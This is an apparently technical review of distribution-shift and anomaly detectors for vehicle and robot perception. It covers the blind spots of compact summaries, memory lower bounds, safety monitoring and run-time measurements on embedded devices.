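Suppose a detector tracks only the mean and variance of one feature. Before a change, the feature is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. After the change, it is 0 three quarters of the time, −2 an eighth of the time, and +2 an eighth of the time. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so the detector cannot distinguish the two distributions, even though they have no values in common.

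Adding the average fourth power to the summary would reveal this change, because that average rises from 1 to 4. The average cosine would also reveal it, rising from 0.54 to 0.65 at a frequency of 1. The average cosines before and after the change are equal only at frequencies that are multiples of 2π, and a randomly drawn frequency is practically never one of these.

Any finite list of averages will miss some changes in the distribution. For example, a summary might store the average cosine and sine at each of 500 random frequencies, which makes 1,000 averages. Given any 1,002 different images, we can look for weights that sum to zero and also make each of the 1,000 weighted sums of cosines and sines zero. These conditions are 1,001 linear equations in 1,002 unknowns, so they have a solution in which some weights are not zero. The images with positive weights form one mixture and those with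 negative weights form another. The two mixtures share no images, but all their average cosines and sines are identical.

The braking camera's summary can miss a simpler kind of change. The camera's feature vectors have 512 numbers, so at least 12 independent directions are at right angles to all 500 frequencies. If a fault shifts every feature vector along one of these directions, no cosine or sine changes, however large the shift. Using 512 or more random frequencies fixes this. Even with 500, the problem matters little for ordinary faults, because a shift in a random direction has only about 2% of its squared length in these directions.

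### How far more frequencies help

Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, studied tests that compare two samples using a fixed number of frequencies. They proved that for infinitely many pairs of different distributions, such a test raises an alarm hardly more often than it would if the distribution had not changed, even with unlimited data.

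For example, two distributions can differ only in fine detail that shows up at high frequencies. Suppose each random frequency has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being high enough to reveal the difference. The next table gives the chance that all the random frequencies are too low.

| Random frequencies | Chance of missing the difference |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 61% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

An exact calculation of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) would include the high frequencies but weight them so lightly that the MMD could not exceed 0.02. At the one-year threshold of 8.5, a detector like Online RFF-MMD would then need at least two and a half hours of frames to detect the change.

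Choi and Kim also proved that the test eventually detects any fixed difference if the number of frequencies grows with the amount of data, however slowly. For sufficiently smooth distributions, the test with a suitable number of frequencies is as sensitive as the exact test, up to constant factors, and takes less computation than comparing all pairs. A car can't easily add frequencies as it drives, because each new one needs an average over past images that the car has already discarded. Engineers therefore have to choose the number before deployment, without knowing which changes will occur.

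Other compact summaries also hide some changes. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun point out that some detectors based on distances between data points will always miss certain changes. A single nonconformity score hides even more, since the detector cannot distinguish between any two kinds of image with the same scores.

### A cyclist in view for two seconds

Some changes are visible in the chosen features but last too short a time for the summary to register them. Suppose a cyclist is in view for 40 frames, or two seconds. An average with a forgetting rate of 0.001 moves by

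1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9%

of the difference between ordinary images and images with the cyclist. Whether this is enough for an alarm depends on how much the average normally varies. If frames were independent, an alarm limit of three standard deviations of the average would be 0.067 standard deviations of a single score. The cyclist would cross it by raising the score by 1.7 standard deviations.

But neighbouring frames are not independent. If the score stays the same throughout each five-second scene, the average varies ten times as much, and the cyclist has to raise the score by about 17 standard deviations.

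A detector that judges each frame separately needs a much smaller rise in the score to trigger an alarm. If normal scores follow a bell curve, the threshold for one false alarm an hour is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a cyclist who raises the score by five standard deviations would probably trigger an alarm on the first frame. A faster running average also helps. With a forgetting rate of 0.05, it covers 87% of a change in the score within 40 frames, but it also reacts more strongly to ordinary changes of scene.

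A CUSUM is designed to detect a lasting change with little delay. For the cyclist, an alarm is useless after two seconds, so the goal is to maximize the probability of an alarm within that time. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) derives an optimal rule for this goal. Its statistic keeps only recent evidence, and its threshold depends on the evidence collected so far. When the time allowed for detection is short, this rule can behave very differently from a CUSUM. A stricter limit on false alarms still lowers the chance of detecting the event in time.

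### A lens that fogs over 30 days

A change can also be too slow to detect from a summary. Suppose the camera's lens fogs at a steady rate over 30 days, or 51.84 million frames. A system like NEWMA compares two moving averages of the same stream, here with forgetting rates of 0.05 and 0.005.

When a feature changes at a steady rate, an average with forgetting rate Λ lags behind it by (1 − Λ)/Λ frames. The fast average is 19 frames behind and the slow one 199, so the gap between them equals 180 frames of fogging:

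180 / 51,840,000 = 0.0000035

The averages therefore differ by about 3.5 millionths of the total change. Even if the frames were independent, the total change would have to be about 40,000 standard deviations for this gap to be as large as the noise in the difference between the averages. The two averages still agree at the end of the month, when the lens is opaque.

A fixed reference, such as the training mean, does not change as the lens fogs. Suppose complete fogging raises the average score by three standard deviations, and a moving average with a rate of 0.005 is compared with the training mean. If frames were independent, the moving average would cross its three-standard-deviation limit after a day and a half. If frames were correlated within five-second scenes, it would take about 15 days.

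Comparing single frames with a fixed reference also works if someone counts the alarms. After 10 days, the average score has risen by one standard deviation, so a threshold that normally gives one false alarm an hour gives about 50.

Two moving averages can detect the fogging if one of them is slow enough. An average with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ covers about three days and lags by almost 10% of the total change. Online RFF-MMD keeps old blocks, so it can compare even longer periods, although its guarantee assumes a single abrupt change. But it discards the blocks before each detected change, so false alarms at every long red light would keep its history too short to reveal the fogging.

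### Combining detectors

The next table compares three detectors on four changes. The moving pair has rates of 0.05 and 0.005, and the three-day average is compared with the training mean.

| Change | Score for each frame | Moving pair | Three-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist for 40 frames | Detects it if the image is unfamiliar | May detect it, but also reacts to new scenes | Misses it |
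| Sudden fog that lasts | Detects it | Detects it only in the first half minute or so | Detects it late |
| Lens fogging over 30 days | Gives more and more alarms | Misses it | Detects it |
| More dusk images in December | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the average features change |

No single detector in the table catches every type of change, so a system needs at least two, one for single frames and one for long periods. All the detectors can use the same feature vector, and the extra averages take only a few kilobytes.

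False alarms add up across detectors, so three detectors with one false alarm a week each can produce three a week between them. Engineers can give each detector a third of the total allowance, which adds little delay. For example, if a betting-based detector multiplies its wealth by 1.4 per frame after a change, raising its alarm threshold from 100 to 300 delays the alarm by three frames, from 14 to 17.

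The alarms also help engineers date and explain a change. If the three-day average raises an alarm but the moving pair does not, the change was probably gradual, so engineers might inspect the lens before looking for a sudden fault.

### When to update the reference

Keriven and colleagues describe the two-phase procedure that normally produces a fixed reference. A program estimates the normal average from training samples, then holds it constant during monitoring. For the braking function, this reference should stay frozen as long as the network and its approved conditions stay the same. It describes the data for which engineers have evidence that the network works, and a month without alarms adds no such evidence.

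A detector with a fixed reference may raise alarms for years after a harmless permanent change, such as the carmaker fitting a new windscreen that tints every image slightly. Engineers can build a new reference, but only after checking that the distance estimates are still accurate. They must also replace the calibration scores, because the old ones were computed against the old reference.

Automatic updates are riskier because a reference that absorbs a little of every day's data will also absorb the effects of the fogging lens. After a mechanic cleans the lens, the images match the training data again, but the detector treats them as abnormal. Updating only on days without alarms does not prevent this, since a slow change may never cause an alarm on any one day. A safer design updates one reference and regularly compares it with a frozen copy of the original. Each reference consists of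 a mean and covariance matrix that take only 0.53 MB, so the car can easily store two.

A moving reference should stop updating when an alarm sounds. Otherwise the changed data gradually become part of the reference, as happens with contamination in conformal martingales, and the alarm may stop while the fault remains. If the reference stays frozen until someone finds the cause, the detector can show when conditions return to normal. If the alarm was false, updating can resume.

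### What limited memory makes impossible

Mathematicians have proved limits that apply to every summary of a given size, although a better-designed summary might have fewer blind spots. They describe a detector's memory by its number of states, which is 2ᵇ for a memory of b bits. Each new input moves the detector from one state to another according to a fixed rule. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) traces this work to Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman in the late 1960s.

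Hellman and Cover considered the simplest case, in which the detector knows both distributions and only has to decide which one produces the data. With unlimited memory and data, the probability of error approaches zero. With S states, it can never fall below

1 / (1 + γ^((S − 1)/2))

however long the stream. To find γ, divide each possible input's probability under one distribution by its probability under the other, then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest.

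Suppose the detector receives one yes-or-no answer per frame, and the answer is "yes" for 40% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones. The ratio of the foggy probability to the clear one is 1.5 for "yes" and 0.67 for "no", so γ is 2.25.

| Memory | States | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 40% |
| 2 bits | 4 | 23% |
| 3 bits | 8 | 5.5% |
| 4 bits | 16 | 0.23% |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.0003% |

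One byte is enough for an error of 1%, even when the shares are 50% and 51%, so a summary of several kilobytes is much larger than necessary for this kind of question.

The machine that comes closest to the limit is a counter with a minimum and a maximum value. It moves up on the input that is the strongest evidence of fog, moves down on the input that is the strongest evidence of clear weather, and ignores all others. At either end, contrary evidence moves it back only with a small probability, so it spends most of its time in the states where errors are least likely. Lowering this probability brings the error closer to the limit but makes the counter slower to respond when fog begins. The formula applies to a stream that is always clear or always foggy, and does not cover detection delay.

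Hellman and Cover showed that for any memory size, there are problems on which every machine without random numbers does little better than guessing, while one with random numbers is almost always right. A clock also helps, because a rule that can depend on the time needs only three states to make the error approach zero. But the clock itself takes memory, and counting a year of frames requires 30 bits.

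### Many types of scene

Memory matters more when a change could affect any of many categories. In uniformity testing, the detector must tell whether k categories are equally common or the distribution is at least ε from uniform in total variation distance. This distance is the share of inputs that would have to change category to make the distribution uniform. Testing against a reference with unequal shares is not much harder, because a known conversion reduces it to uniformity testing with 6k categories and a distance of ε/3.

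Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2022) proved in *On The Memory Complexity of Uniformity Testing* that the number of states a detector needs grows at least in proportion to k + 1/ε, even with unlimited data, where k is the number of categories and ε is the size of the smallest shift it must detect. Suppose a network sorts frames into 1,000 equally common types of scene, and the detector must notice when 10% of frames move to other types. If the detector has at most 799 states and keeps revisiting all of them, some shift of at least this size leaves the long-run share of time it spends in each state unchanged. Nine bits give only 512 states, so every 9-bit detector of this kind has such a blind spot.

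The proof resembles the counting argument for cosines. In the long run, the machine must enter each state as often as it leaves it, which gives one equation per state. If there are many more types of scene than equations, the share of each type can change without affecting any equation.

Berg and colleagues also designed a machine that solves the problem with at most on the order of k × log(k) / ε states. For the 1,000 types, this is about 17 bits of memory, plus a few for constants that the formula leaves out. The machine compares two types at a time by waiting for long runs of one of them. The number of frames it needs grows exponentially with 1/ε, so it uses little memory but takes a long time.

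Li and Lyu (2025), in *Multi-Pass Streaming Lower Bounds for Uniformity Testing*, proved a limit on this trade-off. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

memory in bits × inputs × passes over the data ≥ k / (2ε²)

For a million types of scene and an ε of 10%, a detector with 100 bits of memory would need about 500,000 frames, or seven hours of video. Without a memory limit, it would need about 100,000. Halving the memory to 50 bits would double the minimum number of frames. In this formula, reading a recording ten times is equivalent to reading ten times as many new frames once. So for this problem, there is little benefit in storing old images just to read them again when a camera steadily supplies new ones.

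Some hidden relationships have a much sharper memory limit, where cutting the memory by a factor of 25 can make a solvable problem practically unsolvable. Suppose each input has 1,000 random yes-or-no features and a label that shows whether the number of "yes" answers in a secret subset is odd. With about a million bits, or 125 KB, a program can find the subset after roughly 1,000 inputs. Ran Raz proved that with fewer than 40,000 bits, or 5 KB, it needs at least 2⁴⁰ inputs, which would take the braking camera more than 1,700 years to collect. The example is artificial, and learning a relationship is harder than noticing a change.

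A simple running sum is sometimes nearly the best detector possible with so little memory. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) proves this for a test that adds the features within each of several blocks, squares the totals and adds up the squares over the stream. The proof applies to the hidden structure that the test is designed to detect.

### Inputs chosen to fool the summary

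A linear sketch multiplies the data by a fixed table of random numbers and adds up the results. Its guarantees usually require that the inputs do not depend on those numbers. They can fail if someone chooses inputs in response to the sketch's outputs, because each output reveals something about the table. With enough attempts, an attacker may find changes to the data that barely affect the sketch.

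Random Fourier features have a similar weakness because their frequencies are fixed. If every car uses the same 500 frequencies, an attacker who extracts them from one car can calculate the 12 hidden directions. Producing a real scene whose features change only in those directions would be much harder.

Known remedies include keeping the random numbers secret, switching between several independent sketches, and adding noise to the outputs, as in differential privacy. Replacing the random numbers regularly also limits what an attacker can learn. A car that compares its images with the training data would need a new reference for each new set of frequencies, so engineers should prepare several sets, with their references, before deployment.

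An attacker who sees the detector's state does not always gain much. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) extends the Hellman and Cover problem to an adversary who knows all past inputs and states. The adversary picks each input's distribution from one set in normal conditions and from another after a change. Managoli and Prabhakaran proved that the detector needs only one extra state to match the best possible error against the two most similar distributions, one from each set.

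In the fog example, suppose the adversary can vary the chance of a "yes" between 30% and 40% in clear weather and between 60% and 70% in fog. With 16 states, the smallest possible error is still 0.23%. This result assumes that the adversary can't go outside these ranges or control the random draw itself.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

The opposite objection to shift detectors is that they react to harmless changes. In the painted-line experiment, the detectors raised an alarm in every run, but the car still got round the corner in about a third of them. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring safety directly.

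Their first example is a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the length and mass of the pole, then ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each combination. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre. For many combinations, the motion was very unlikely under the training conditions, but the controller, a small neural network, still balanced the pole. Changes in mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity tended to make the controller perform worse.

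Their monitor starts from a written safety rule, such as keeping at least 0.3 metres from every wall. At each step it does the following:

1. A neural network predicts the vehicle's next five states from its last five. A state consists of position, speed and heading.
2. The monitor calculates the smallest predicted safety margin, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required distance.
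3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.
4. Five steps later, it compares the predicted margin with the real one and adjusts the allowance.

The adjustment uses adaptive conformal prediction. The allowance is a high quantile of past errors, and the monitor updates the intended error rate δₜ by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δₜ, which makes the next allowance more cautious. Over a long period, the allowance is too small at 10% of steps, whatever the inputs. After T steps, the share can exceed 10% by at most 21/T, so in a run of 200 steps it is at most 20.5%.

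This guarantee does not require frames to be independent or conditions to stay the same, which is an advantage over the guarantees for shift detectors. But it covers only the average over time, so the errors could occur just when the car is about to crash. In the experiments, the measured rates dropped suddenly where driving was difficult, such as at sharp corners.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles. One was a small car that drove through a corridor using 21 lidar beams, and the shifts were missing beams or added noise. The other was a racing car trained with one other car on the track and tested with up to five. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of violations the monitor predicted, followed by the percentage of alarms that were correct.

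| Test | Prediction without an allowance | Adaptive allowance | Adaptive allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | 48 / 100 | 56 / 92 | 94 / 76 |
| Strong lidar noise | 79 / 97 | 96 / 61 | 98 / 79 |
| Five other cars | 82 / 71 | 97 / 54 | 98 / 59 |

With retraining, the alarms came almost five steps ahead on average, close to the maximum. In the test with missing beams, most of the improvement came from retraining the prediction network on cases from the changed conditions where it had made large errors, so the result does not show how well the monitor would work when a new fault first appeared. With five other cars, about four in ten alarms were still wrong. Apart from the cart example, Lin and colleagues compared their design only with other ways of predicting violations, so the tests do not show whether it works better than a shift detector.

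The published algorithm also stores every past error. At 20 steps a second, this would take up 2.5 GB a year. The monitor could keep only the latest 1,000 errors in 4 KB without losing the long-run guarantee, because the rule corrects δₜ after every mistake.

Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that their monitor has error-free information about the map, the vehicle's state and all obstacles. This assumption provides the main argument for monitoring inputs, because the network in the braking function may misjudge the distance to the obstacle. If a bicycle is 10 metres away and the network estimates 40, the monitor calculates an ample margin and raises no alarm. A detector that compares the image with the training data does not use the estimate, so it can still flag the bicycle as unfamiliar.

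The warning time is another limitation for braking. At 20 steps a second, five steps last a quarter of a second, in which a car at 95 kilometres an hour covers 6.6 metres. The monitor could predict further ahead, but less accurately.

The two approaches can work together if the car responds differently to their alarms. When only the input detector raises an alarm, the car's distance estimates may be wrong, so it can slow down or rely more on another sensor. When the safety monitor predicts a collision, the car should brake at once.

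## Memory, speed and energy measured on embedded devices

Several monitors running at once have to share a computer with the braking network and the controller. Many of the run times reported so far come from desktop computers, but the machines that carry learning-enabled components often have much less memory and power.

### Device classes and their limits

A microcontroller is a cheap chip with its own small memory, used in household appliances and sensors. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on small devices that keep learning while in use. It defines this class of device by RAM on the order of a megabyte, a clock below 500 MHz and power below 500 mW. Single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi have thousands of times more RAM, and cars and robots can carry even more powerful computers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested traffic-sign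 recognition in a moving car using a $399 Jetson Orin Nano.

| Device | RAM | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Processor built into a motion sensor | 8 KB | about 1 mW |
| Common microcontrollers | 20 to 520 KB | 10 to 600 mW |
| Jetson Nano or Raspberry Pi 4 | 2 to 4 GB | a few watts |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 7 to 25 W |

A microcontroller stores its program code and finished network weights in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. These are written once, before deployment. RAM has to hold everything that changes, including the current input, the network's intermediate results and any buffer of recent data, all at the same time. Pavan and colleagues therefore judge whether a method is feasible by its peak RAM use. A single image from the braking camera takes 2.3 MB, too much for the RAM of any common microcontroller in the table.

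Shift detectors suit the division of memory into flash and RAM. The reference, the calibration scores and the random frequencies don't change during monitoring, so they can be stored in flash. Only the running summary and the current calculation need RAM.

### Drift detectors on microcontrollers

*A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2022) describes an early example, a detector that ran on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller board with 264 KB of RAM. For each class of normal data, the detector stores the average of the training inputs and a running average of recent inputs. It adds up the distances between these two averages for all classes and reports a change when the total passes a threshold.

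One test used vibrations from cooling fans, with 511 features per input, close to the braking camera's 512. The detector and its classifier needed 69 KB, compared with 619 KB and 1,933 KB for two methods that collect inputs in batches. At four bytes per feature, a batch of 235 inputs alone takes up 480 KB, so neither batch method would fit on the Pico.

The detector saved memory but took longer to report a change. On records of network traffic whose distribution changed partway through, it reported the change after 843 inputs at the earliest, while both batch methods needed 296. Yamada and Matsutani attribute the delay to a high threshold and suggest tuning it by hand. The detector can also miss short changes if its window is too long. When a damaged fan ran for only 50 inputs, it detected the change with windows of 10 and 50 inputs but missed it with a window of 150.

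*Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (Angioli, Persson and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller board, with 96 KB of RAM, 512 KB of flash and an 84 MHz processor. The detector must recognise faulty toy cars by their sound after training only on normal recordings. It uses a reservoir, a network with fixed random weights. Every 32 ms, a new slice of sound slightly changes the reservoir's state of 64 numbers, so the state is a running summary of the recording. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance between the final state and the states from normal recordings, whose mean is assumed to be zero.

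Two simplifications made the method much faster. An ordinary reservoir multiplies its state by a 64 by 64 table of random weights at every step. Angioli and colleagues instead arranged the state's 64 numbers in a ring and passed each to its neighbour, which removed the table. They also calculated the distance once per recording instead of at every step. The second change also raised the AUROC, probably because early states reflect only the start of the recording.

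The next table compares the result with the standard autoencoder in MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for small devices. The benchmark requires an AUROC above 85.

| Detector on the same board | Time per step | Energy per step | Flash | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 8-bit | 24.5 ms | 1,828 µJ | 270 KB | 86.0 |
| Reservoir, same input | 3.6 ms | 264 µJ | 176 KB | 89.7 |
| Reservoir, smaller input | 0.32 ms | 24 µJ | 24 KB | 86.9 |

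The reservoir is about 7 times as fast as the autoencoder when both use the same input, and 76 times as fast when the reservoir uses the smaller input. The autoencoder needs five slices at once because it has no memory of earlier sound, and its AUROC falls below the target when it gets only one. With a step every 32 ms, the autoencoder would draw 57 mW on average and the reservoir with the smaller input would draw 0.75 mW.

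A nearest-neighbour detector that stored all the training data needed 7 GB and was less accurate than the compact summary, with an AUROC of 80.0. The obstacle to using another detector, a mixture of 128 Gaussians, was the permanent storage needed for its parameters, about 650 KB.

Angioli and colleagues estimated energy by multiplying the measured time by a fixed power from the chip's datasheet, so the energy ratios equal the time ratios. They computed the sound features on another computer and left that work out of the totals, as the benchmark allows. The detector trained only on normal sounds, but they used some recordings of abnormal sounds to help choose its settings.

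A device could also build its own reference, since the matrix behind the Mahalanobis distance can be computed in one pass over the data. For a vector of 64 numbers, the matrix takes 16 KB. Angioli and colleagues propose updating it continuously but have not tested this. Such updates would carry the risk described for the fogging lens.

*TCUQ* (2025) measures energy more directly, from the current through a small resistor in the board's power supply, and subtracts the idle power. TCUQ estimates a network's uncertainty from how consistent its outputs are over time, and updates its conformal calibration as data arrive. It took 48 ms per input to recognise spoken words on a small microcontroller, compared with 86 and 98 ms for two methods that combine several models, or several outputs of one model. On the same board, TCUQ also fitted in memory for small colour photographs, while both other methods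 ran out.

### The features usually cost more than the test

In the fan experiment on the Pico, the classifier took 149 ms per input and the distance calculation took 10.6 ms. The difference is much larger for camera images. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Converting its 512-number feature vector into 500 pairs of cosines and sines takes 256,000 multiplications, about 7,000 times fewer.

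In measurements by Angioli and colleagues, the board took about 7.3 clock cycles per multiplication with the larger input. At that speed, a rough estimate is that the conversion would take 22 ms, which fits between two frames of the braking camera, and that ResNet-18 would take more than two and a half minutes, even if the board had enough memory for it.

How much computation a detector adds therefore depends heavily on whether it can reuse features the component already computes. A detector based on the braking network's features adds little, but an autoencoder has to process the image again. Pavan and colleagues found that most of the works they surveyed keep a fixed, pretrained network at the front, and that this network does most of the computation. They conclude that embedded devices currently benefit more from hardware that runs networks efficiently than from hardware that trains them.

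### Autoencoders on single-board computers

Feature networks and autoencoders for images need at least a single-board computer, and engineers often have to compress them even there. The most common method is quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. For 8-bit integers, a program calculates

integer = real value / scale + zero point, rounded

where the scale and zero point come from the range of values in typical data. Going from 32 to 8 bits reduces a model to about a quarter of its size.

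In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) tested quantization on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with a Google Edge TPU, a USB accelerator. Their detector examines optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image between frames, and flags unfamiliar motion such as a car swerving into the lane. They compared it with a β-VAE scored by its latent code and a VAE scored by its reconstruction error.

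| Detector | 32-bit, processor only | 8-bit, with accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | 149 ms, 8.7 MB | 58 ms, 2.4 MB |
| β-VAE, latent code | 231 ms, 14.3 MB | 21 ms, 3.7 MB |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 347 ms, 101 MB | 492 ms, 25.5 MB |

The VAE became slower because its score requires the decoder, and most of the decoder's layers could not run on the accelerator. Sending intermediate results back over USB took more time than the accelerator saved. This is a practical reason to use scores that need only the encoder. The optical-flow detector could process 17 frames a second, a little too slow for the braking camera.

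Quantization slightly reduced the detection performance of all three methods. An earlier step reduced it more: Feng and colleagues cut the optical-flow detector's input from six successive flow fields to one, because the full detector took about half a second on the Raspberry Pi. In a test on simulated dangerous motion, with thresholds set to catch 95% of cases, 79% of alarms were correct with six fields and 37% with one.

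The same research group in Singapore then searched for inputs that take fewer resources to process. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) varied the image size, the resizing method and the use of colour with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. They then quantized the best resulting detectors. The test images came from a miniature town for toy-sized robot cars, with rain, snow and changes of brightness added by software.

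The procedure cut the β-VAE's response time by 37.5% and its AUROC by 3.5%. For the optical-flow detector, it cut them by 51.2% and 0.7%. The β-VAE's combined AUROC for rain and brightness fell only from 83.1 with the original colour images of 224 by 224 pixels to 80.2 with grey images of 29 by 29 pixels. But with some small images, the β-VAE could not detect one type of change. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, its AUROC was 82 for brightness but 50 for rain, which is no better than guessing.

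Other expected savings did not appear on the devices. On the Jetson Nano, 16-bit numbers were often slower than 32-bit ones, apparently because converting the numbers took more time than it saved. Splitting the detector into several parallel programs generally lengthened its response time. The accelerator also did not support one of the β-VAE's standard operations, and the obvious replacement spoiled the latent code until Yuhas and colleagues changed how the network represented its variances.

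In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) combined quantization with pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the original. The β-VAE had 17 million weights and took up 67 MB. Removing one layer reduced it to 7 million weights and 27 MB. The combined procedure cut the β-VAE's execution time by 38% and lowered its AUROC by 1%.

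Peak RAM was again larger than the model size suggests. After quantization to 8 bits, the β-VAE took up about 18 MB, but a single pass through it needed a further 40 to 91 MB, depending on the type of quantization. A successor, *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025), reports memory as the total size of the numbers stored in the model. Engineers choosing a device would also need to know the working memory.

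Bansal and colleagues found that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how far engineers can compress a detector. Reconstruction quality stayed stable until they had removed about 60% of the weights, but detection got much worse after about 50%. Their procedure therefore checks the AUROC at every step, which requires examples of abnormal data. An engineer whose examples cover only rain and brightness will not notice if compression removes the ability to detect a bicycle.

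Even before compression, the β-VAE flagged 25% of normal images at its chosen setting. At the braking camera's frame rate, it would raise five false alarms a second, so the detector was fast enough but not ready for a road vehicle.

The older run times are also out of date. In *OrEdge* (2026), a detector for faults in computer systems took 210 to 802 ms per sample on a Raspberry Pi 3 and 31 to 125 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5. If the optical-flow detector sped up by the same factor, its 32-bit version would take about 23 ms without an accelerator.

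### A monitor in a humanoid robot's control loop

A monitor on a walking robot must finish each check within a fixed control step. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) monitored a Unitree G1 humanoid, whose controller runs 50 times a second, or once every 20 ms. It took 1.63 ms per step in the simulation benchmark and also ran at the full 50 steps a second on the physical robot.

RAPT reads the robot's internal sensors, such as those that measure joint positions. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next. For each reading x, the network gives an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the score is

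½ [ln σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

The same error therefore counts for less in a reading that normally varies a lot. RAPT raises an alarm if the score for any single reading, or the average score over all readings, is far above its highest value during calibration. In simulation, checking each reading separately worked better than checking only the average, because many faults affect just a few joints or sensors.

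Munn and colleagues trained the network on simulated movement and set the thresholds from three one-minute runs of the real robot. They then recorded 15 normal runs and 63 with a problem, such as a push, a collision, an extra load or a failed motor. The table shows the results on the real robot and the run times from the simulation benchmark.

| Detector | Time per step | Problems detected | False alarms |
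|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.45 ms | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |
| Recurrent VAE | 1.77 ms | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Isolation forest | 4.32 ms | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| RAPT | 1.63 ms | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |

Adding a check that each reading stays within its normal range raised the number detected to 56 without causing more false alarms. All four detectors finish well within 20 ms, so accuracy matters more than speed in choosing between them. The fastest one flagged more than half of the normal runs.

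The evidence on false alarms is thin. One of the 15 normal runs produced a false alarm, so the true rate could be as high as 28% per run at 95% confidence. No normal run lasted more than ten minutes, so together they covered at most two and a half hours. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one robot for short periods.

An average run time also doesn't show how long the slowest steps take. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that a detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a more powerful computer that drew 8 to 12 W during the test, took 5 ms on average and 8.9 ms at most. The difference is harmless for a train door, which takes several seconds to open or close, but engineers designing a braking function must plan for the longest time.

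### What researchers test on small devices

The robot trials are unusual because most work on small devices uses standard data sets. In the survey by Pavan and colleagues, research on new methods mostly uses collections of small photographs, handwritten digits or spoken words. Applied work deals with other problems, such as adapting to one person's voice, interpreting muscle signals or correcting a drifting sensor. Only spoken keyword recognition and, to a lesser extent, human movement recognition appear regularly in both groups.

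Continuing change is the least studied case. Most of the works assume that the data change once, at deployment, and then stay the same. According to the survey's tables, only six address repeated changes that make old knowledge obsolete, and two of those use an explicit change detector. Researchers often create a change by adding artificial noise or blur to a standard data set. Two of the six address sensor calibration, the only practical application in the group. One of these ran on the 8 KB processor inside a motion sensor and corrected errors caused by temperature.

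Researchers report time, memory and energy in ways that are hard to compare. Some give the time for one input and others the time for a whole training run, which can differ by orders of magnitude. Many leave the buffer of recent data out of the memory figure, although it often takes up the most memory. None of the works on repeated change reports energy use, even though a device that adapts continuously uses energy for adaptation as long as it runs. The practical works rarely state how much power or delay their application allows.

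Another gap is that most of the new methods need labels for incoming data, and a deployed device seldom has them. Detectors that use only inputs don't need labels, so they may be easier to deploy than the learning methods that would run after an alarm.

*Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) criticises MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for small devices, for measuring energy and speed with different set-ups and for including activities other than running the model in the energy measurement.

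### Leaving detection to a server

Some systems detect shifts on a server instead of on the device. In *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (2026), Marinova, Pandey and colleagues assume that a microcontroller-based camera lacks the memory to detect them. The device classifies 64 images at a time and sends at least 15 of them to a server, starting with those most likely to show an anomaly. The server compares the scores of the latest images with those of the previous batch. If they differ significantly, it sends the device a retrained network.

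The server stores up to 3,000 images, about 83 MB at the size used, and retrains the network after each batch, neither of which a microcontroller could do. In simulations with artificial fog, frost, noise and brightness changes, the server sent updates after fewer than 10% of the batches, and the device performed almost as well as it did with an update after every batch. Sending the same number of updates at random times was less effective.

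Detection was mediocre. On one set of photographs, the server found 39 of 54 shifts and raised false alarms in 35 of the 701 batches without a shift, which matches the 5% rate its threshold allows. A false alarm here only triggers an unnecessary update, but the same rate would be unacceptable if every alarm made a car slow down. The simulations also assume that the radio link never fails and that correct labels reach the server in time for training.

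The assumption about memory is too pessimistic for detection alone. The device already runs an image network, and two running averages of that network's features would take a few kilobytes. But the device lacks the memory for retraining and for tests that need many stored images.

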